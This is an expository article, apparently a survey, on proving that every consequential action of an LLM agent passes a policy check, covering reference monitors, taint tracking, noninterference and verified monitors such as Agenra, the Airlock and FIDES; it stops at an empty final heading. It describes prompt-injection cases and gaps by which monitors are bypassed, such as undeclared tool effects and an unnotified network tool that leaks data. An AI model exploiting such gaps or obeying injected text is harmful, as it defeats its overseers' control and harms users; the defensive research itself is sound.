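# Proving that every consequential action of an LLM agent passes through a policy check

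## What it means to check every action of an agent

An LLM agent consists of a large language model, which only produces text, and a harness, the ordinary software that turns some of that text into actions such as sending email, changing files, paying bills and running programs. The text depends on everything in the model's input, which may include web pages and emails from strangers, so developers place a policy check between the model's output and the action. Complete mediation means that no consequential action takes effect without a policy check of that specific action. Researchers hope to prove it with taint tracking (marking data by origin and following the marks), information-flow types (having a compiler follow the marks) and dataflow analysis (working out from a program's code which values can reach which operations).

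### The agent loop and an example

The harness assembles an input from the user's request, standing instructions, descriptions of the available tools and the results of earlier steps. The model returns text, which may contain a tool call (a structured request that names a function and gives its arguments). If it does, the harness runs the function and adds the result to the next input. The cycle repeats until the model returns a final answer.

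*Agents as Software* (Barke and Murali, 2026) describes an LLM agent's program as scattered across prompts, tools, memories and workflows, and adds that the agent may revise its plans, instructions or generated code during a run. An auditor therefore has no single source file that shows what the agent can do.

Many effects come directly from tools, as when a payment function contacts a bank. Other tools run code that the model has just written, and that code can start child processes, which are further programs that open their own files and network connections. A malicious operation can be hidden among harmless ones in a single tool execution. For this reason *AgentBouncer* (2026), a defence for programming agents, works on system calls, the requests a running program makes to the operating system's kernel for services.

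An example is an assistant that pays the invoices it finds in a user's email. It has four tools: `read_email` returns messages, `send_money` transfers an amount to a payee, `write_file` stores text on disk, and `run_shell` executes a command line. Its policy requires the account number in a payment to be copied from the user's request or an address-book entry. The invoice may supply the amount, and the supplier's name on it may determine which entry the assistant looks up, but the invoice may never supply the account number. The rule targets both fraudulent invoices with "new bank details" and prompt injection, in which an attacker plants text in a document so that the model follows it as an instruction.

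*Intent-Conditioned Argument Mediation for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) makes a similar distinction. Arguments that carry authority must match the user's request, while content arguments may also take values from documents. Deciding which values come from the user is tricky. The method accepts any value that appears verbatim in the request, even if an injected document also contains it, so a fragment of an address such as "ager@company.com" passes. A hardened version requires any network endpoint to equal the one resolved from the request.

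An action is consequential if it has an effect that the policy covers. `send_money` is a clear example. `read_email` has no effect that the payee rule covers, though a privacy policy might well cover it. If the address book is stored in a file that `write_file` can overwrite, writing to that file can create a new payee, so the policy has to cover that write as well. `run_shell` is also consequential because it can reach the bank's website without calling `send_money`.

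### The reference monitor

The idea of a check that nothing can bypass comes from a study for the US Air Force, which wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer. The threat was a malicious user who was authorised to log in and write programs. In *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, Anderson (1972) described an expert panel's solution, the reference monitor, which compares every reference by any program to any program, data or device with a list of authorised references. An agent's model is in a similar position to that user, because it has legitimate access to the tools but an outsider may have influenced how it uses them.

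Anderson required the mechanism to be tamper-proof, always invoked, and small enough to be completely analyzed and tested. For the invoice assistant, "tamper-proof" means that no tool call can alter the checking code, the policy or the address book. "Always invoked" means that every payment goes through the check, including one that a script or a retry routine sends. The mechanism must be small because otherwise nobody could establish that it meets the first two requirements.

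Anderson's example of failure was a Honeywell computer, the HIS 635, running the GCOS III operating system. A hardware register confined each user program to its own memory, but programs relied on the system's supervisor for input and output, and most of the supervisor ran with the bounds check suspended, so the check was not always invoked. The supervisor did not qualify as the monitor itself, because with its supporting software it contained between 200,000 and 300,000 instructions, far too many to analyse completely, and penetration teams had broken into it, which showed that it could not protect itself. A harness can have the same flaw if `send_money` contains a careful check but a large body of helper code holds the same bank credentials and has no check. By Anderson's reasoning, that helper code is then part of the security mechanism and must also be tamper-proof and small.

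Anderson also wanted a proof because a team that tries to break into a system may find flaws, but if it finds none, the system's security is still unknown. A proof has limits, because it assumes that the system has identified its users correctly, that communications are secure and that the hardware works. For example, someone who has stolen the user's password can still name any payee.

In 1975 Saltzer and Schroeder made the second requirement a general design principle called complete mediation, under which a system must check every access to every object for authority. Zhang, Su and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Agents Should Employ Security Principles*, apply the principle to agents and stress that the check must happen at each attempt, not only the first. This makes it risky to reuse earlier decisions. *AgentBouncer* sends requests that its fixed profile does not cover to a language model,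 stores the verdicts and reuses them for the rest of the run. It can also extend a permission from one resource to everything below a common ancestor, such as a directory. The system still intercepts each call, but it allows some calls because of a judgement it made about a different call. If the user removes a supplier from the address book during a run, a stored permission to pay that supplier is out of date.

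The check also has to come before the effect. *Kairos* (2026) places a monitor at the boundary of an isolated environment. It can hold back a change to a file by applying it to a copy, but an action that affects an outside party, such as a payment, is irreversible once the agent has sent it.

Finally, the action that runs must be the same one that was checked. Suppose the check approves a payment to Acme, but another process swaps the account number before the harness contacts the bank. The payment that is sent was never checked. *Intent-Conditioned Argument Mediation for Tool-Using LLM Agents* guards against this with a hash, a short fingerprint of the approved call. The mediator recomputes the hash just before running the tool and refuses to run it if the hash has changed.

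### Labels, flows and analyses

A monitor can apply the payee rule only if it has a record of where an account number came from, and labels provide that record. Denning's *A Lattice Model of Secure Information Flow* (1976) gave labels a mathematical form. In this model, every object has a security class, a relation → defines which classes may flow into which, and an operator ⊕ gives the class of a result computed from several inputs.

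For the assistant, let a label be the set of sources behind a value. A payment reference that combines the user's wording with an invoice number then carries {user, email}. This is the join of {user} and {email}, the least restrictive label that is at least as restrictive as each of them. In Denning's terms, A → A ⊕ B and B → A ⊕ B, and whenever A → C and B → C, also A ⊕ B → C. Choosing the least restrictive label matters in practice because a harness that labelled every value with every possible source would be safe but would never make a payment.

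A label can be fixed for a location or depend on the data stored there. The payee argument of `send_money` has a fixed label that allows only the user and the address book as sources, while a draft file takes the label of its current contents. The simplest kind of label is taint, which marks a value that untrusted or secret data may have influenced.

Denning was concerned with confidentiality, which keeps information away from the wrong destinations. The payee rule concerns integrity, which keeps out information from the wrong sources. Sabelfeld and Myers (2003), in *Language-Based Information-Flow Security*, cite Biba's observation that integrity is the dual of confidentiality.

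If the assistant copies an account number from an invoice into a payment, the flow is explicit. An implicit flow passes through a decision:

```
payee := Acme
if the email contains "overdue" then payee := Bolt
```

Both account numbers come from the address book, but the email determines which one is used. Denning pointed out that the email affects the result even when the second assignment never runs, because a payment to Acme reveals that the word was absent. A tracker that follows only the assignments a program executes does not record this influence. It could keep a restrictive label on everything after the decision, but this leads to what Sabelfeld and Myers call label creep, in which labels become more restrictive during a run until the results are too restricted to use. The payee rule stated above allows this flow because it restricts where the account number is copied from, not how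 the program chooses among known suppliers.

Noninterference is much stricter. *Security Policies and Security Models* (Goguen and Meseguer, 1982) defines it for groups of users: one group does not interfere with another if what the first does with certain commands has no effect on what the second can see. For the assistant, this means comparing the payments from two runs with the same request and address book but different emails. Any difference in the payments counts as interference. Because model outputs are usually partly random, the comparison must hold the random choices fixed or compare the sets of possible outcomes. An assistant that pays invoices fails this test by design, since different invoices require different amounts. It could pass only if the amount and the choice of supplier were exempted through endorsement, which is the deliberate relabelling of untrusted data as trusted.

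Static analysis examines a program before it runs. A static tool might search the harness's code for any route to the bank that avoids the check. Dynamic analysis follows the program while it runs, as a monitor does when it stops one particular payment. Denning and Denning (1977), in *Certification of Programs for Secure Information Flow*, built a static check into the work of a compiler and proved that it certifies a program only if the program is secure. The converse fails. Their check rejects

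```
if x = 0 then if x ≠ 0 then y := z
```

where the policy forbids a flow from z to y, although the assignment can never execute. Some such loss is unavoidable, because the exact question is undecidable: a procedure that always answered it correctly would also solve the halting problem, that is, decide for any program whether it ever stops.

So a static analysis has to err, and soundness determines which kind of error it may make. An analysis is sound if, whenever it reports that all paths are checked, they are. A sound tool may flag an unchecked payment in code that never runs, but it must not approve a harness in which an unchecked payment can run. A speaker at SPLASH (2016), a programming-languages conference, pointed out that a sound static analysis usually means one that catches all bugs, while a sound dynamic analysis usually means one that warns only of true bugs.

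Real tools rarely meet the static standard. In *In Defense of Soundiness*, Livshits and colleagues (2015) wrote that every realistic whole-program analysis tool they knew of made deliberately unsound choices. A typical one is to treat `eval`, the JavaScript function that runs a string as code, as doing nothing unless the tool can determine the string in advance. They concede that such omissions usually matter, since very few larger JavaScript programs avoid `eval`, but add that many uses of analysis, such as general bug-finding, can tolerate unsoundness. A proof of complete mediation can't tolerate it, and the strings that `run_shell` is designed to run are not available before the run begins.

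### Why mediation is not noninterference

Complete mediation and noninterference are different kinds of property, and a proof of one does not deliver the other. Clarkson and Schneider (2009), in *Hyperproperties*, supply the vocabulary. They model a run as a trace, a sequence of states. A trace property is a set of acceptable traces, and a system satisfies it if all of its traces belong to the set. Access control is one of their examples: at every step, the rights that an operation requires must be among those its requester held in the state before. Complete mediation has the same form. A run t is acceptable if

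```
for every i: if t[i] is a consequential effect e,
then for some j < i, t[j] is a check that allowed e
```

where e is one particular payment, so that a single approval does not cover two. Anyone with a full record of one run can decide whether that run complied.

Noninterference cannot be judged from a single run. Suppose a log shows that an email arrived and that Acme then received 900 euros. Whether the email interfered depends on what would have happened with a different email, which the log does not show. Clarkson and Schneider's version of Goguen and Meseguer's definition requires that, for every run, the system also has a run with no secret inputs and the same public events. Clarkson and Schneider call such a condition on the whole set of runs a hyperproperty. Finkbeiner (2025), in *Logics and Algorithms for Hyperproperties*, likewise holds that information flow cannot be judged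 from individual executions.

Complete mediation and noninterference do not imply each other. If the assistant checks every payment against the address book but lets the email decide which supplier to pay, it has complete mediation but not noninterference. A variant that ignores email and pays the same rent to the same landlord each month, without any check, satisfies noninterference but has no mediation.

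Barke and Murali's specifications for agents include both conditions on a single run and hyperproperties. The rule that an agent may delete only resources it owns is a condition on a single run. They classify the requirement that output not depend on content from a potential junk source as a hyperproperty. Conditions on a single run already appear in the agent-reliability work they surveyed, and they present hyperproperties as a natural extension.

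Clarkson and Schneider note that narrowing a system's behaviour never breaks a trace property but can break a hyperproperty. Their example is a program that outputs 0, 1 or a secret bit, choosing freely among the three. Its possible outputs do not depend on the secret. A version that always outputs the secret bit only narrows the program's choices, yet it leaks the secret. For agents, this favours mediation, a trace property, over noninterference, a hyperproperty. If a proof shows that the harness checks every payment whatever text the model produces, the proof holds for any particular model, because that model produces only some of the possible texts. The developer can therefore replace the model without redoing the proof. Proofs of noninterference do not generally carry over in this way.

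Taint tracking identifies what influenced a call. The payee check needs this information, and access control alone cannot provide it because, as Sabelfeld and Myers explain, access control restricts the release of data but not its later spread. But a correct label does not show that any check consulted it. For example, the harness might have a routine for scheduled payments that reads account numbers from a file and contacts the bank directly. Even if the number in the file is correctly labelled {email}, the routine can send the money without any check of that label. *Kairos* identifies a wider gap of this kind, which is that monitors placed where the harness dispatches tool calls cover only the actions that the agent declares.

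What influenced an action is also a poor guide to whether the action was justified. *From Agent Traces to Trust*, a survey of agent records by Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), separates influence from justification because a tool output can influence a decision without justifying it, and a false item in an agent's memory can cause an action without giving it any support. For example, the label {email} on a payment amount is equally accurate whether the invoice is honest or forged.

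A system that checks every action can still enforce a bad policy. *Agenra* (2026), a language for agent authorisation with a formally verified core, states among its assumptions that a compromised directory can return a wrong address while the monitor correctly follows its lookup rule, and that the monitor cannot enforce a rule that nobody wrote. For the invoice assistant, the directory is the address book. If an attacker persuades the user to save a false account number under Acme's name, the attacker will receive the money even though the monitor works as designed.

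Missing rules cause similar failures. Barke and Murali describe an email agent that reads a message, leaks a password and then sends a permitted reply. A specification that covers only reading and replying does not catch the leak. They suggest forbidding every action that the specification does not expressly allow. This would stop the leak, but the assistant could still pay Acme 90,000 euros on an invoice that should have been for 900, because payments to Acme are allowed and the payee rule does not limit the amount.

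## What has to be proved, and monitors that come with proofs

A proof about a monitor takes the policy as given, good or bad, and shows that no run of the agent breaks it. The argument is short, but it depends on four obligations about the software around the monitor, which are much harder to establish.

### The theorem and its four obligations

Suppose the invoice assistant's policy combines the payee rule with a limit of 2,000 euros on total payments. The model proposes an action a, which is a call to `send_money` that transfers 900 euros to Acme.

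*Are You Still the Agent I Authorized?* (Zhang and Zhang, 2026) distinguishes two sets of effects for such an action. Req(a) is the set of effects that the monitor has verified as requested. Eff(S, a) is the set that the action actually produces when it runs in state S, which includes anything that can change the outcome, such as the tool's code and settings. Here Req(a) contains one transfer, 900 euros to Acme. If the bank also takes a fee of 5 euros, Eff(S, a) contains two transfers, and the monitor has checked only one of them.

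A history is a finite sequence of effect sets, one for each action so far, and the policy is the set P of acceptable histories. The empty history belongs to P. Deleting effects from a history in P, or cutting off its end, must give another history in P. The payment policy qualifies, because removing a payment can neither raise the total nor add a forbidden account. The monitor keeps a record H of the requests it has allowed and applies one rule:

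```
allow a  if and only if  H · Req(a) is in P
```

Here H · Req(a) is the record with Req(a) appended. When the monitor allows an action, it extends the record first and then lets the action run. The theorem is that the effects of every run form a history in P, whatever the model proposes, if four obligations hold:

1. Interception: every consequential effect comes from an action that the monitor intercepted and allowed.
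2. Containment: Eff(S, a) ⊆ Req(a) for every allowed action, in the state in which it runs.
3. Identity: the action that runs is the action that the monitor checked, and it runs at most once per check.
4. Integrity: the agent cannot alter the monitor's code, policy or record.

Interception fails if helper code holds the bank credentials. Containment fails if the bank charges an unannounced fee, identity fails if an account number changes after the check, and integrity fails if a tool can overwrite the address book.

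### The induction over the trace

Let E be the history of effects that have actually occurred. The proof shows that after every proposal, H is in P and E is contained in H, meaning that each set in E is a subset of the corresponding set in H.

Before the first proposal, H is empty. By interception, no effect has occurred, so E is also empty and both statements hold. Now suppose they hold at some point in the run and the model proposes a.

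If the monitor denies a, the record stays as it was. By interception a has no effect, so E also stays as it was.

If the monitor allows a, by integrity it applied the intended rule to the true record, so H · Req(a) is in P. By identity, the action that runs is a, so the new effects are Eff(S, a). By containment, these are a subset of Req(a), so the extended history E · Eff(S, a) is contained in H · Req(a), and both statements still hold.

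Deleting effects from a history in P leaves it in P, so E is in P at every step, even halfway through an action, when only some of its effects have occurred. The argument doesn't depend on why the model proposed a, so it holds whether the model is careless or controlled by an attacker.

Two conditions are easy to overlook. First, the monitor must handle proposals one at a time. If it judged two payments of 1,500 euros simultaneously against an empty record, it would allow both and break the 2,000-euro limit. Second, the policy must still hold if some of the recorded effects never happened, which rules out policies where one effect is a precondition for another. Under the rule "pay only after backing up the ledger", the monitor could allow a payment because the record lists a backup that in fact failed. For such rules, the monitor has to wait for the tool's result. *Agenra* counts a failed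 call against its quota, but lets only a successful directory lookup supply an address for later calls.

### What a run-time monitor can enforce

In 2000 Fred Schneider showed that a monitor that can do nothing but watch a run and stop it can enforce only safety properties. A safety property is a trace property for which every violation occurs at some finite point in the run and nothing later can repair it. This is because the monitor observes only one run, so it cannot enforce a condition that compares runs, and it observes only the past, so it cannot allow a bad step on the chance that a later step will make up for it. It must also stop the run at a definite point, so every violation of a property it enforces must occur at a definite point.

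The payment policy is a safety property, because one forbidden payment violates it regardless of what happens later. "Every genuine invoice eventually gets paid" is not a safety property, because an unpaid invoice may still be paid later. A monitor can't enforce that requirement, and it can't enforce noninterference either, because noninterference is a hyperproperty. It can enforce a stricter safety property that implies noninterference, but it will then stop some harmless runs.

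A monitor that can only block actions can enforce only safety properties, and not all of them. "Acme gets paid by Friday" is a safety property because any violation happens at a definite moment, but such a monitor cannot make the payment happen. David, Guarnieri and Gervais (2026), in *Alignment Contracts for Agentic Security Systems*, note that monitors that can also edit a run, for example by inserting actions, can enforce some policies that are not safety properties. Their own proofs cover only monitors that allow or block actions.

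Complete mediation is itself a safety property, because an unchecked payment is a violation that nothing later can undo. But the monitor cannot enforce it, since an unchecked payment never reaches the monitor. Evidence that every consequential action is intercepted has to come from somewhere else, such as the structure of the harness, the language it is written in, or the operating system.

### Proofs that the decisions follow the policy

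Several groups have carried out versions of the induction in full. David and colleagues did so for agents that test the security of websites. Such an agent needs to attack the client's systems and nobody else's. Its contract lists the permitted targets, the allowed and forbidden kinds of effect, budgets, and where each class of data may go. An event is admissible if its target is in scope, the contract allows its kind of effect and does not forbid it, it and all earlier events together stay within each budget, and every declared disclosure goes to a permitted destination.

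In the paper's example, the client permits up to 10,000 requests to subdomains of example.com, using only GET and HEAD, the two ordinary ways of reading a web page. The monitor allows the agent's request for an administration page, which redirects the agent to admin.example-corp.com. The monitor blocks the next request because that address is on a different domain. Another page contains a hidden instruction to send all findings to evil.com. The monitor blocks that request for the same reason and doesn't need to detect the injection.

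Their central theorem concerns a function that takes any finite sequence of proposed events and keeps only the admissible ones. It states that the resulting sequence always satisfies the contract. The proof is by induction, and Lean, a proof assistant (a program that checks each step of a formal proof), has verified it. The theorem is close to obvious, since the function removes every inadmissible event. It applies to real effects only if the real system behaves like the function.

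Filtering events as they arrive also avoids the halting problem. David and colleagues show that this problem rules out any general method of certifying in advance that a tool is free of forbidden effects. The monitor's task is easier because it checks one concrete event at a time. If it keeps running totals for the budgets, the computation needed for each check does not grow with the length of the run.

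*Agenra* goes further towards a working system because the functions with the proofs are the ones that run. Its Python harness passes every proposed call to a compiled Lean core, which holds the security state. In one example, the agent must send the public fields of a private report to Alice, once. The policy requires a body produced by the `Sanitize` tool, an address from a designated directory lookup, and at most one attempt to send. The agent refers to stored values by handles, so it cannot submit the private report while claiming to submit the sanitized version. Lean fetches the values behind the handles and checks the body's label and origin, the recipient, and the remaining quota on two permission lists, one for the user and one for the application. It then deducts the attempt from the quota before Python calls the mail tool. If the mail tool fails, Lean does not restore the quota,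 because the failed attempt may have sent something.

The policy can also require a reviewer to approve the exact call. An approval specifies the operation, the stored values and the concrete arguments, and the core marks it as used before sending the call. An edited summary needs a new approval, as does one that the agent has recomputed, even if the text is identical.

The theorems in *Agenra* cover more than quotas and approvals:

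- Both permission lists cover every effect that the core admits, and no permission exceeds its quota.
- If a rule requires an argument to come from a particular tool, the value in the admitted call does come from a successful run of that tool, either directly or through copying steps that the policy declares.
- Each approval leads to at most one call, and that call matches it exactly.
- A message that leaves the system contains nothing derived from a confidential source, except through a release step that the application trusts. The deployed core satisfies a restricted form of this theorem.

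None of these theorems ensures that the agent can finish its work, since a monitor that denied everything would satisfy them all. *Agenra* therefore treats useful behaviour as a separate property to prove when a policy is revised. Suppose the monitor searches two permissions in order, the first for one deletion of B and the second for one deletion of A. If someone widens the first to cover either object, the agent can delete A twice. But deleting A now uses up the first permission, so the agent can no longer delete A and then B. The system tries to prove that every sequence of calls the old policy allowed is still possible under the new one. On 51 revisions written by the system's developers, it certified all 21 that preserved the old workflows and none of the 30 that did not.

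*Proof-Carrying Contracts* (Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi, 2026) requires the agent to submit a formal proof that a call is safe. Its monitor, the Airlock, only checks that proof. The approach builds on proof-carrying code, a technique from 1997 in which a program comes with a proof of its own safety.

A contract consists mainly of a condition C on the system's state and, for each tool, a model of the states that a call may bring about. The agent sees only part of the state. For a proposed call, the Airlock itself writes down the statement that needs a proof:

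```
for every active state s that matches the agent's view and satisfies C:
    the tool's model allows at least one state s′ after s, and
    every s′ that the model allows satisfies C
```

The states s′ include intermediate states of the call, such as a payment in transit. Without the first condition, a call the model did not cover would pass trivially, because there would be no s′ to check.

Their example is a travel agency's agent that books a trip for a family. The contract caps spending at 2,000 euros, allows only hotels with a recorded rating of at least 7, and allows the passport to be sent only to the consulate. The agent tries to book a hotel that pays the agency a commission, but it can't prove that the booking is allowed because the hotel has no rating. It requests one and gets a 5, and a repeated request returns the same recorded 5. Later the agent receives an email with instructions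 to send the passport to another address, and again it can't prove that the action is allowed. The agent gets its fee only when it can prove that the visa has arrived and that every night has a booking.

This arrangement lets a contract contain conditions that no program could decide on the spot, and the contract's author doesn't have to work out in advance which actions are safe in which situations. The drawback is that the agent must find a proof for each call, and a coarse tool model can make a proof impossible even for a harmless call. Unlike a monitor that only blocks calls, the Airlock can also act on its own. Between calls it runs a control routine that can close the contract and refund the client before a deadline passes.

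### From checked requests to real effects

All of these proofs are about a description of the agent's actions, and interception and containment make that description match what happens. David and colleagues combine much of both in what they call the Effect Observability Assumption. To apply their theorem, a developer has to show that every real effect has a correct event representing it, that every event reaches the monitor before execution and cannot run after a denial, and that the event lists every disclosure the contract is meant to control. They state that the deployment must meet these conditions and that Lean has not checked them. Their Lean development includes a sample deployment, but "safe" there means only that a mediation flag is set to true.

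What a monitor can detect depends on where it runs. A hook in the operating system's kernel can detect that a program is contacting a server, but encryption hides whether the request is a GET or a POST. A contract that distinguishes the two therefore needs a check before encryption, in the tool's wrapper or in a proxy. Even there, the event in David and colleagues' model records the request's destination, method and size but not its content. If two requests match on all three, the monitor can't tell them apart, even if one contains a secret.

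*Agenra* gets Req(a) from declarations that the application's developer writes for each tool. For example, the declaration for `Send` lists one effect, a message to the address given as the recipient. The core checks every declared effect and assumes there are no others. In one experiment, the developers registered a tool for batch operations with fewer effects than it performed, and the monitor allowed an undeclared deletion. The core also assumes that the declared inputs are complete. If a tool reads a file that its declaration does not mention, the label on its output can be wrong, and the theorem about confidential sources no longer applies.

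Zhang and Zhang show how containment can fail even when the monitor works correctly. A coding agent has permission to edit files and run tests locally. The harness then loads a new network tool without notifying the monitor, and the agent runs the tests with their output directed to the new server. The request includes only a local test, so the monitor allows it, and data leaves the machine. The agent can repeat this without limit. All the other conditions of their theorem hold, so strengthening them would not help.

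To address this, Zhang and Zhang have the monitor calculate an upper bound on everything the agent could do in the current state, and allow an action only if that bound lies within the user's grant. The halting problem rules out an exact calculation when the permitted actions include shell commands, so the bound has to be an overestimate and the monitor will sometimes refuse harmless actions. They leave how to construct a good bound as an open problem. They also note that containment doesn't prevent harmful combinations of permitted actions, such as reading a secret and then sending a message that leaks it.

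Ciliberto and colleagues define containment in terms of states instead of effects. Their coverage assumption is that a tool's model includes every state the real call can pass through, including changes that other people or services make in the meantime, such as a hotel cancelling a booking. This assumption is harder to meet if the agent can act outside the Airlock. An agent that could delete emails while a mail-reading tool was running would add its own changes to that tool's effects. The developer would then have to model that particular agent or allow for anything that any agent might do.

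They avoid this with reference executions, which are runs of a tool on a fixed input while none of the agent's processes is running. The agent here includes the LLM, the code that drives it and any process that these start. The isolation assumption is that the agent influences the system only through calls that the Airlock executes, and cannot affect a call once it has started. Under this assumption, a tool can do nothing with an agent present that it could not do in a reference execution, so a developer can justify the tool's model once, without an agent, and use the justification for all agents.

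This replaces the impossible task of predicting an adversarial model with the familiar one of building a sandbox. Ciliberto and colleagues suggest a container or small virtual machine that has no access to the Airlock's files, memory or credentials and no network route, except to the model's provider if the contract permits it. That exception lets whatever the agent writes into a prompt leave the sandbox without a proof.

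Even perfect coverage concerns only the recorded state, which can be wrong. A ledger can show 1,900 euros when a hotel has charged 2,100. Ciliberto and colleagues therefore add two assumptions before they conclude anything about the world. The first is that the recorded state remains a true description of the world, and the second is that the contract's condition, when true of the record, implies the protection the parties wanted. Arithmetic can be enough to establish the second. If the record always overstates spending and the contract caps the recorded amount, it also caps actual spending.

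### Running the checked call and protecting the monitor

The proofs depend on the executed call being identical to the approved one. *Agenra* proves that, within the Lean core, an approval matches the call, including the stored values behind its arguments. However, Python contacts the mail server, not the core, so the guarantee assumes that Python runs exactly the operation and arguments that Lean checked. Comparing a hash of the call just before execution narrows this gap but adds the comparison code to the trusted base.

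Even when the action stays the same, the state can change during the several seconds an agent may need to write its proof. Ciliberto and colleagues therefore have the proof cover this delay. The agent names the view it started from and a number n, and proves that the call is safe after up to n further steps of the Airlock's control routine. If more steps pass, or another call runs first, the request expires. An accepted proof authorises only one execution, so the agent can't use it to make the same payment twice.

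The Airlock writes the statement to be proved. If the agent could choose the statement, it could submit a valid proof of something irrelevant.

Designs usually protect the monitor's integrity by keeping it where the agent cannot reach it, and they assume that this separation works. The parties to a proof-carrying contract can use remote attestation, in which hardware provides evidence of what software is running, to confirm that the Airlock is the build they inspected. *Agenra* offers less protection because its boundary relies on object identity inside one Python process. This is adequate against a model that can only propose calls, but it does not isolate arbitrary Python code. If the invoice assistant's `run_shell` or a code-running tool shares that process or can write to its files, the integrity assumption fails even if the Lean proofs are sound.

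### Rules from written policies

*Agenra*'s experiments show the effect of a rule missing from P. In attacks that tried to make an agent send the raw report, an unguarded Qwen model sent it in 15 of 20 runs and an unguarded Hermes model in 1 of 20. The verified monitor and a simple guard that the developers wrote by hand each reduced both counts to zero. When the developers replayed recorded calls, however, the verified monitor admitted five that the handwritten guard rejected, because the monitor's policy did not yet have a rule for which tool had to produce the message body. Adding a rule fixed the problem.

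Most organisations have their policies in prose, which somebody has to turn into rules. *NOMOS* (Yu, Kim and Choi, 2026) presents a compiler that turns a written policy into a gate, a program that allows or blocks each tool call without consulting a model. Only one of the compiler's four passes uses a language model, to extract candidate rules from the text. The gate relies on facts from tool results and the user's messages, never on the agent's own claims.

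Extraction often produced unusable rules. The model turned "authenticate the user before any action" into a rule that blocked every tool until the user had been authenticated. This included the two lookup tools that perform authentication, so no conversation could get past the rule. Another rule required the user's confirmation before eight tools that only read data, so the agent would have had to ask permission to check a flight's status. Other rules referred to arguments that their tools do not have.

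A later pass looks for such defects using the rules, the tools' interfaces and small tables about the rule vocabulary, without a theorem prover. It repaired or rejected 29 of 79 candidate rules on airline tasks from τ²-bench, a benchmark of customer-service agents that must follow written policies, and 7 of 53 on retail tasks. After all the passes, 10 airline rules and 5 retail rules remained. When Yu and colleagues removed the checks, most of the rules in the resulting gates could not work. The checks were still needed with a larger model, since 6 of its 91 candidates read an argument that the tool did not take.

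These checks show that a rule can function, but not that it expresses the policy. One rule from a development policy passed them but refused 95.9% of one tool's calls in runs where the agent had completed its task correctly. Yu and colleagues found the problem by replaying old transcripts through the gate. In a separate test with prompt injections, the gate allowed an attacker's calendar entry because the compiled condition was weaker than the clause it came from.

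The gates nevertheless cut the share of data-changing calls that violated the policy from 66.3% to 2.6% on airline tasks and from 30.8% to 6.9% on retail tasks. Yu and colleagues counted violations against a separate encoding of the policy, so the remaining violations may come from gaps in the gates' rules rather than from failures to enforce them.

### When the monitor is unsure of the facts

Some policies depend on facts that no program can determine with certainty, such as whether a document contains personal data. The monitor may then have to rely on a classifier that is sometimes wrong. *Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents* (Solko-Breslin, Mudrakarta and colleagues, 2026) replaces the yes-or-no guarantee with a bound on the probability of a violation.

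Their monitor builds on a common design in which the monitor predicts the next state from the current state and the call before a tool runs. If the policy forbids the predicted state, the monitor discards it and blocks the call. Otherwise, it lets the tool run and adopts the predicted state. The proof uses the same induction as before, but containment now depends on the function that predicts the next state.

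With uncertain facts, the obvious method is to round each probability to yes or no. Solko-Breslin and colleagues show how this fails. An agent wants to send an outside service a text based on two earlier messages, and the policy forbids this if either message refers to a certain company's confidential business. A classifier gives probabilities of 0.45 and 0.25. With a threshold of 0.5, both round to "no" and the monitor allows the call. But the probability that at least one message is sensitive is about 0.59 if the two are independent, and it can be as high as 0.70 if they are not:

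```
independent:   1 − (1 − 0.45)(1 − 0.25) ≈ 0.59
worst case:    0.45 + 0.25 = 0.70
```

Their monitor uses the worst case over all possible dependencies. The time needed for an exact calculation grows exponentially with the number of facts, so the monitor computes a faster estimate that can be too high but never too low. It may therefore block a safe call, but it cannot let through a call whose risk exceeds the limit.

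The probabilistic guarantee is weakest when attackers can influence the inputs. To bound a tool's error rate, a developer tests it on labelled examples and calculates a confidence limit. If a detector makes no mistakes in 100 independent trials, the upper limit on its error rate is about 3% at 95% confidence. That limit is meaningful if future inputs resemble the test examples, but a prompt injector can search for inputs on which the detector fails. Solko-Breslin and colleagues assume that attackers do not affect error rates, either because the classifier sees only trusted inputs or because its developers have made it robust, and they leave others to justify that assumption. They also assume that the attacker can neither bypass the monitor nor change the policy. The probabilistic guarantee therefore carries the same obligations as the deterministic one, and also needs an assumption about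 classifiers that is hard to defend under attack, when agents most need protection.

### Which obligations have proofs

The decision rule is the best-supported part of the theorem, since proof assistants have checked the induction or parts of the running code. The obligations that connect the rule to real effects are still mostly assumed.

| | David and colleagues | Ciliberto and colleagues | *Agenra* |
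|---|---|---|---|
| Decisions follow the policy | Lean proof for a model of the monitor | Proof, given a sound proof checker | Lean proofs for parts of the running core |
| Interception | Assumption | Assumption, with a sandbox to support it | Assumption |
| Containment | Assumption about how events represent effects | Assumption about each tool's model | Assumption about each tool's declaration |
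| Identity | Assumption | Assumption that the Airlock follows its algorithm | Proof for approvals inside the core; trust in the Python code that runs the call |
| Integrity | Assumption | Assumption, with attestation of the running build | Assumption |

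## Tracking taint around the agent loop

To enforce the payee rule, a harness has to compute labels while the agent runs. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) presents FIDES, a Microsoft system that computes labels as the agent runs and checks them before each tool call.

### The loop and the check in FIDES

FIDES divides the harness into two parts. The planner receives the latest message and returns one of three actions: query the model, call a tool, or finish with an answer. The planning loop carries out that action and passes the outcome back to the planner. Labels follow the data through the loop:

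1. The user's request and the developer's instructions start out as trusted and public.
2. A model response takes the join of the labels on everything in the model's input, because the harness cannot tell which parts influenced the response.
3. Before a tool call, the loop checks the labels against the policy and stops if the check fails.
4. If the check succeeds, the tool runs. Its result takes the join of the labels on the call, the arguments and all stored data that the tool reads. Anything the tool writes to storage takes the same label.

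The call has one label for the decision to make it and a separate label for each argument. Costa and colleagues give two basic policies. The first permits a consequential action only if the call and its arguments are trusted. The second permits a call that sends data only if every recipient may read that data. In an example from Microsoft's *Information-flow control*, Alex's assistant reads a sales preview from Priya and a question from Marco. Only Alex was party to both emails, so a reply that draws on both has the label {Alex}, and the assistant may not send it to Marco on its own. The second policy limits what an injected call can leak, but it does not stop prompt injection.

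The simplest planner adds every tool result to the conversation. This causes label creep: once the invoice assistant had read an email, it could not pay anyone. FIDES avoids this by hiding results in variables:

```
on a tool result v with label ℓ:
    if ℓ ⊑ label of the conversation:
        add v to the conversation
    else:
        store v and ℓ in a new variable x
        add only the name x to the conversation

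on a tool call from the model:
    replace each variable name with its value and label
    pass the call to the loop, which checks it
```

Here ℓ ⊑ m means that m is at least as restrictive as ℓ. The model can pass a variable to a tool without seeing its contents. If it needs to know something about them, it can send a question to an isolated model, which has no tools and whose answer goes into another variable. Alternatively, it can inspect the variable, which reveals the contents but raises the conversation's label. The isolated model comes from the "dual LLM" pattern that the programmer Simon Willison proposed in 2023.

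### An invoice payment, step by step

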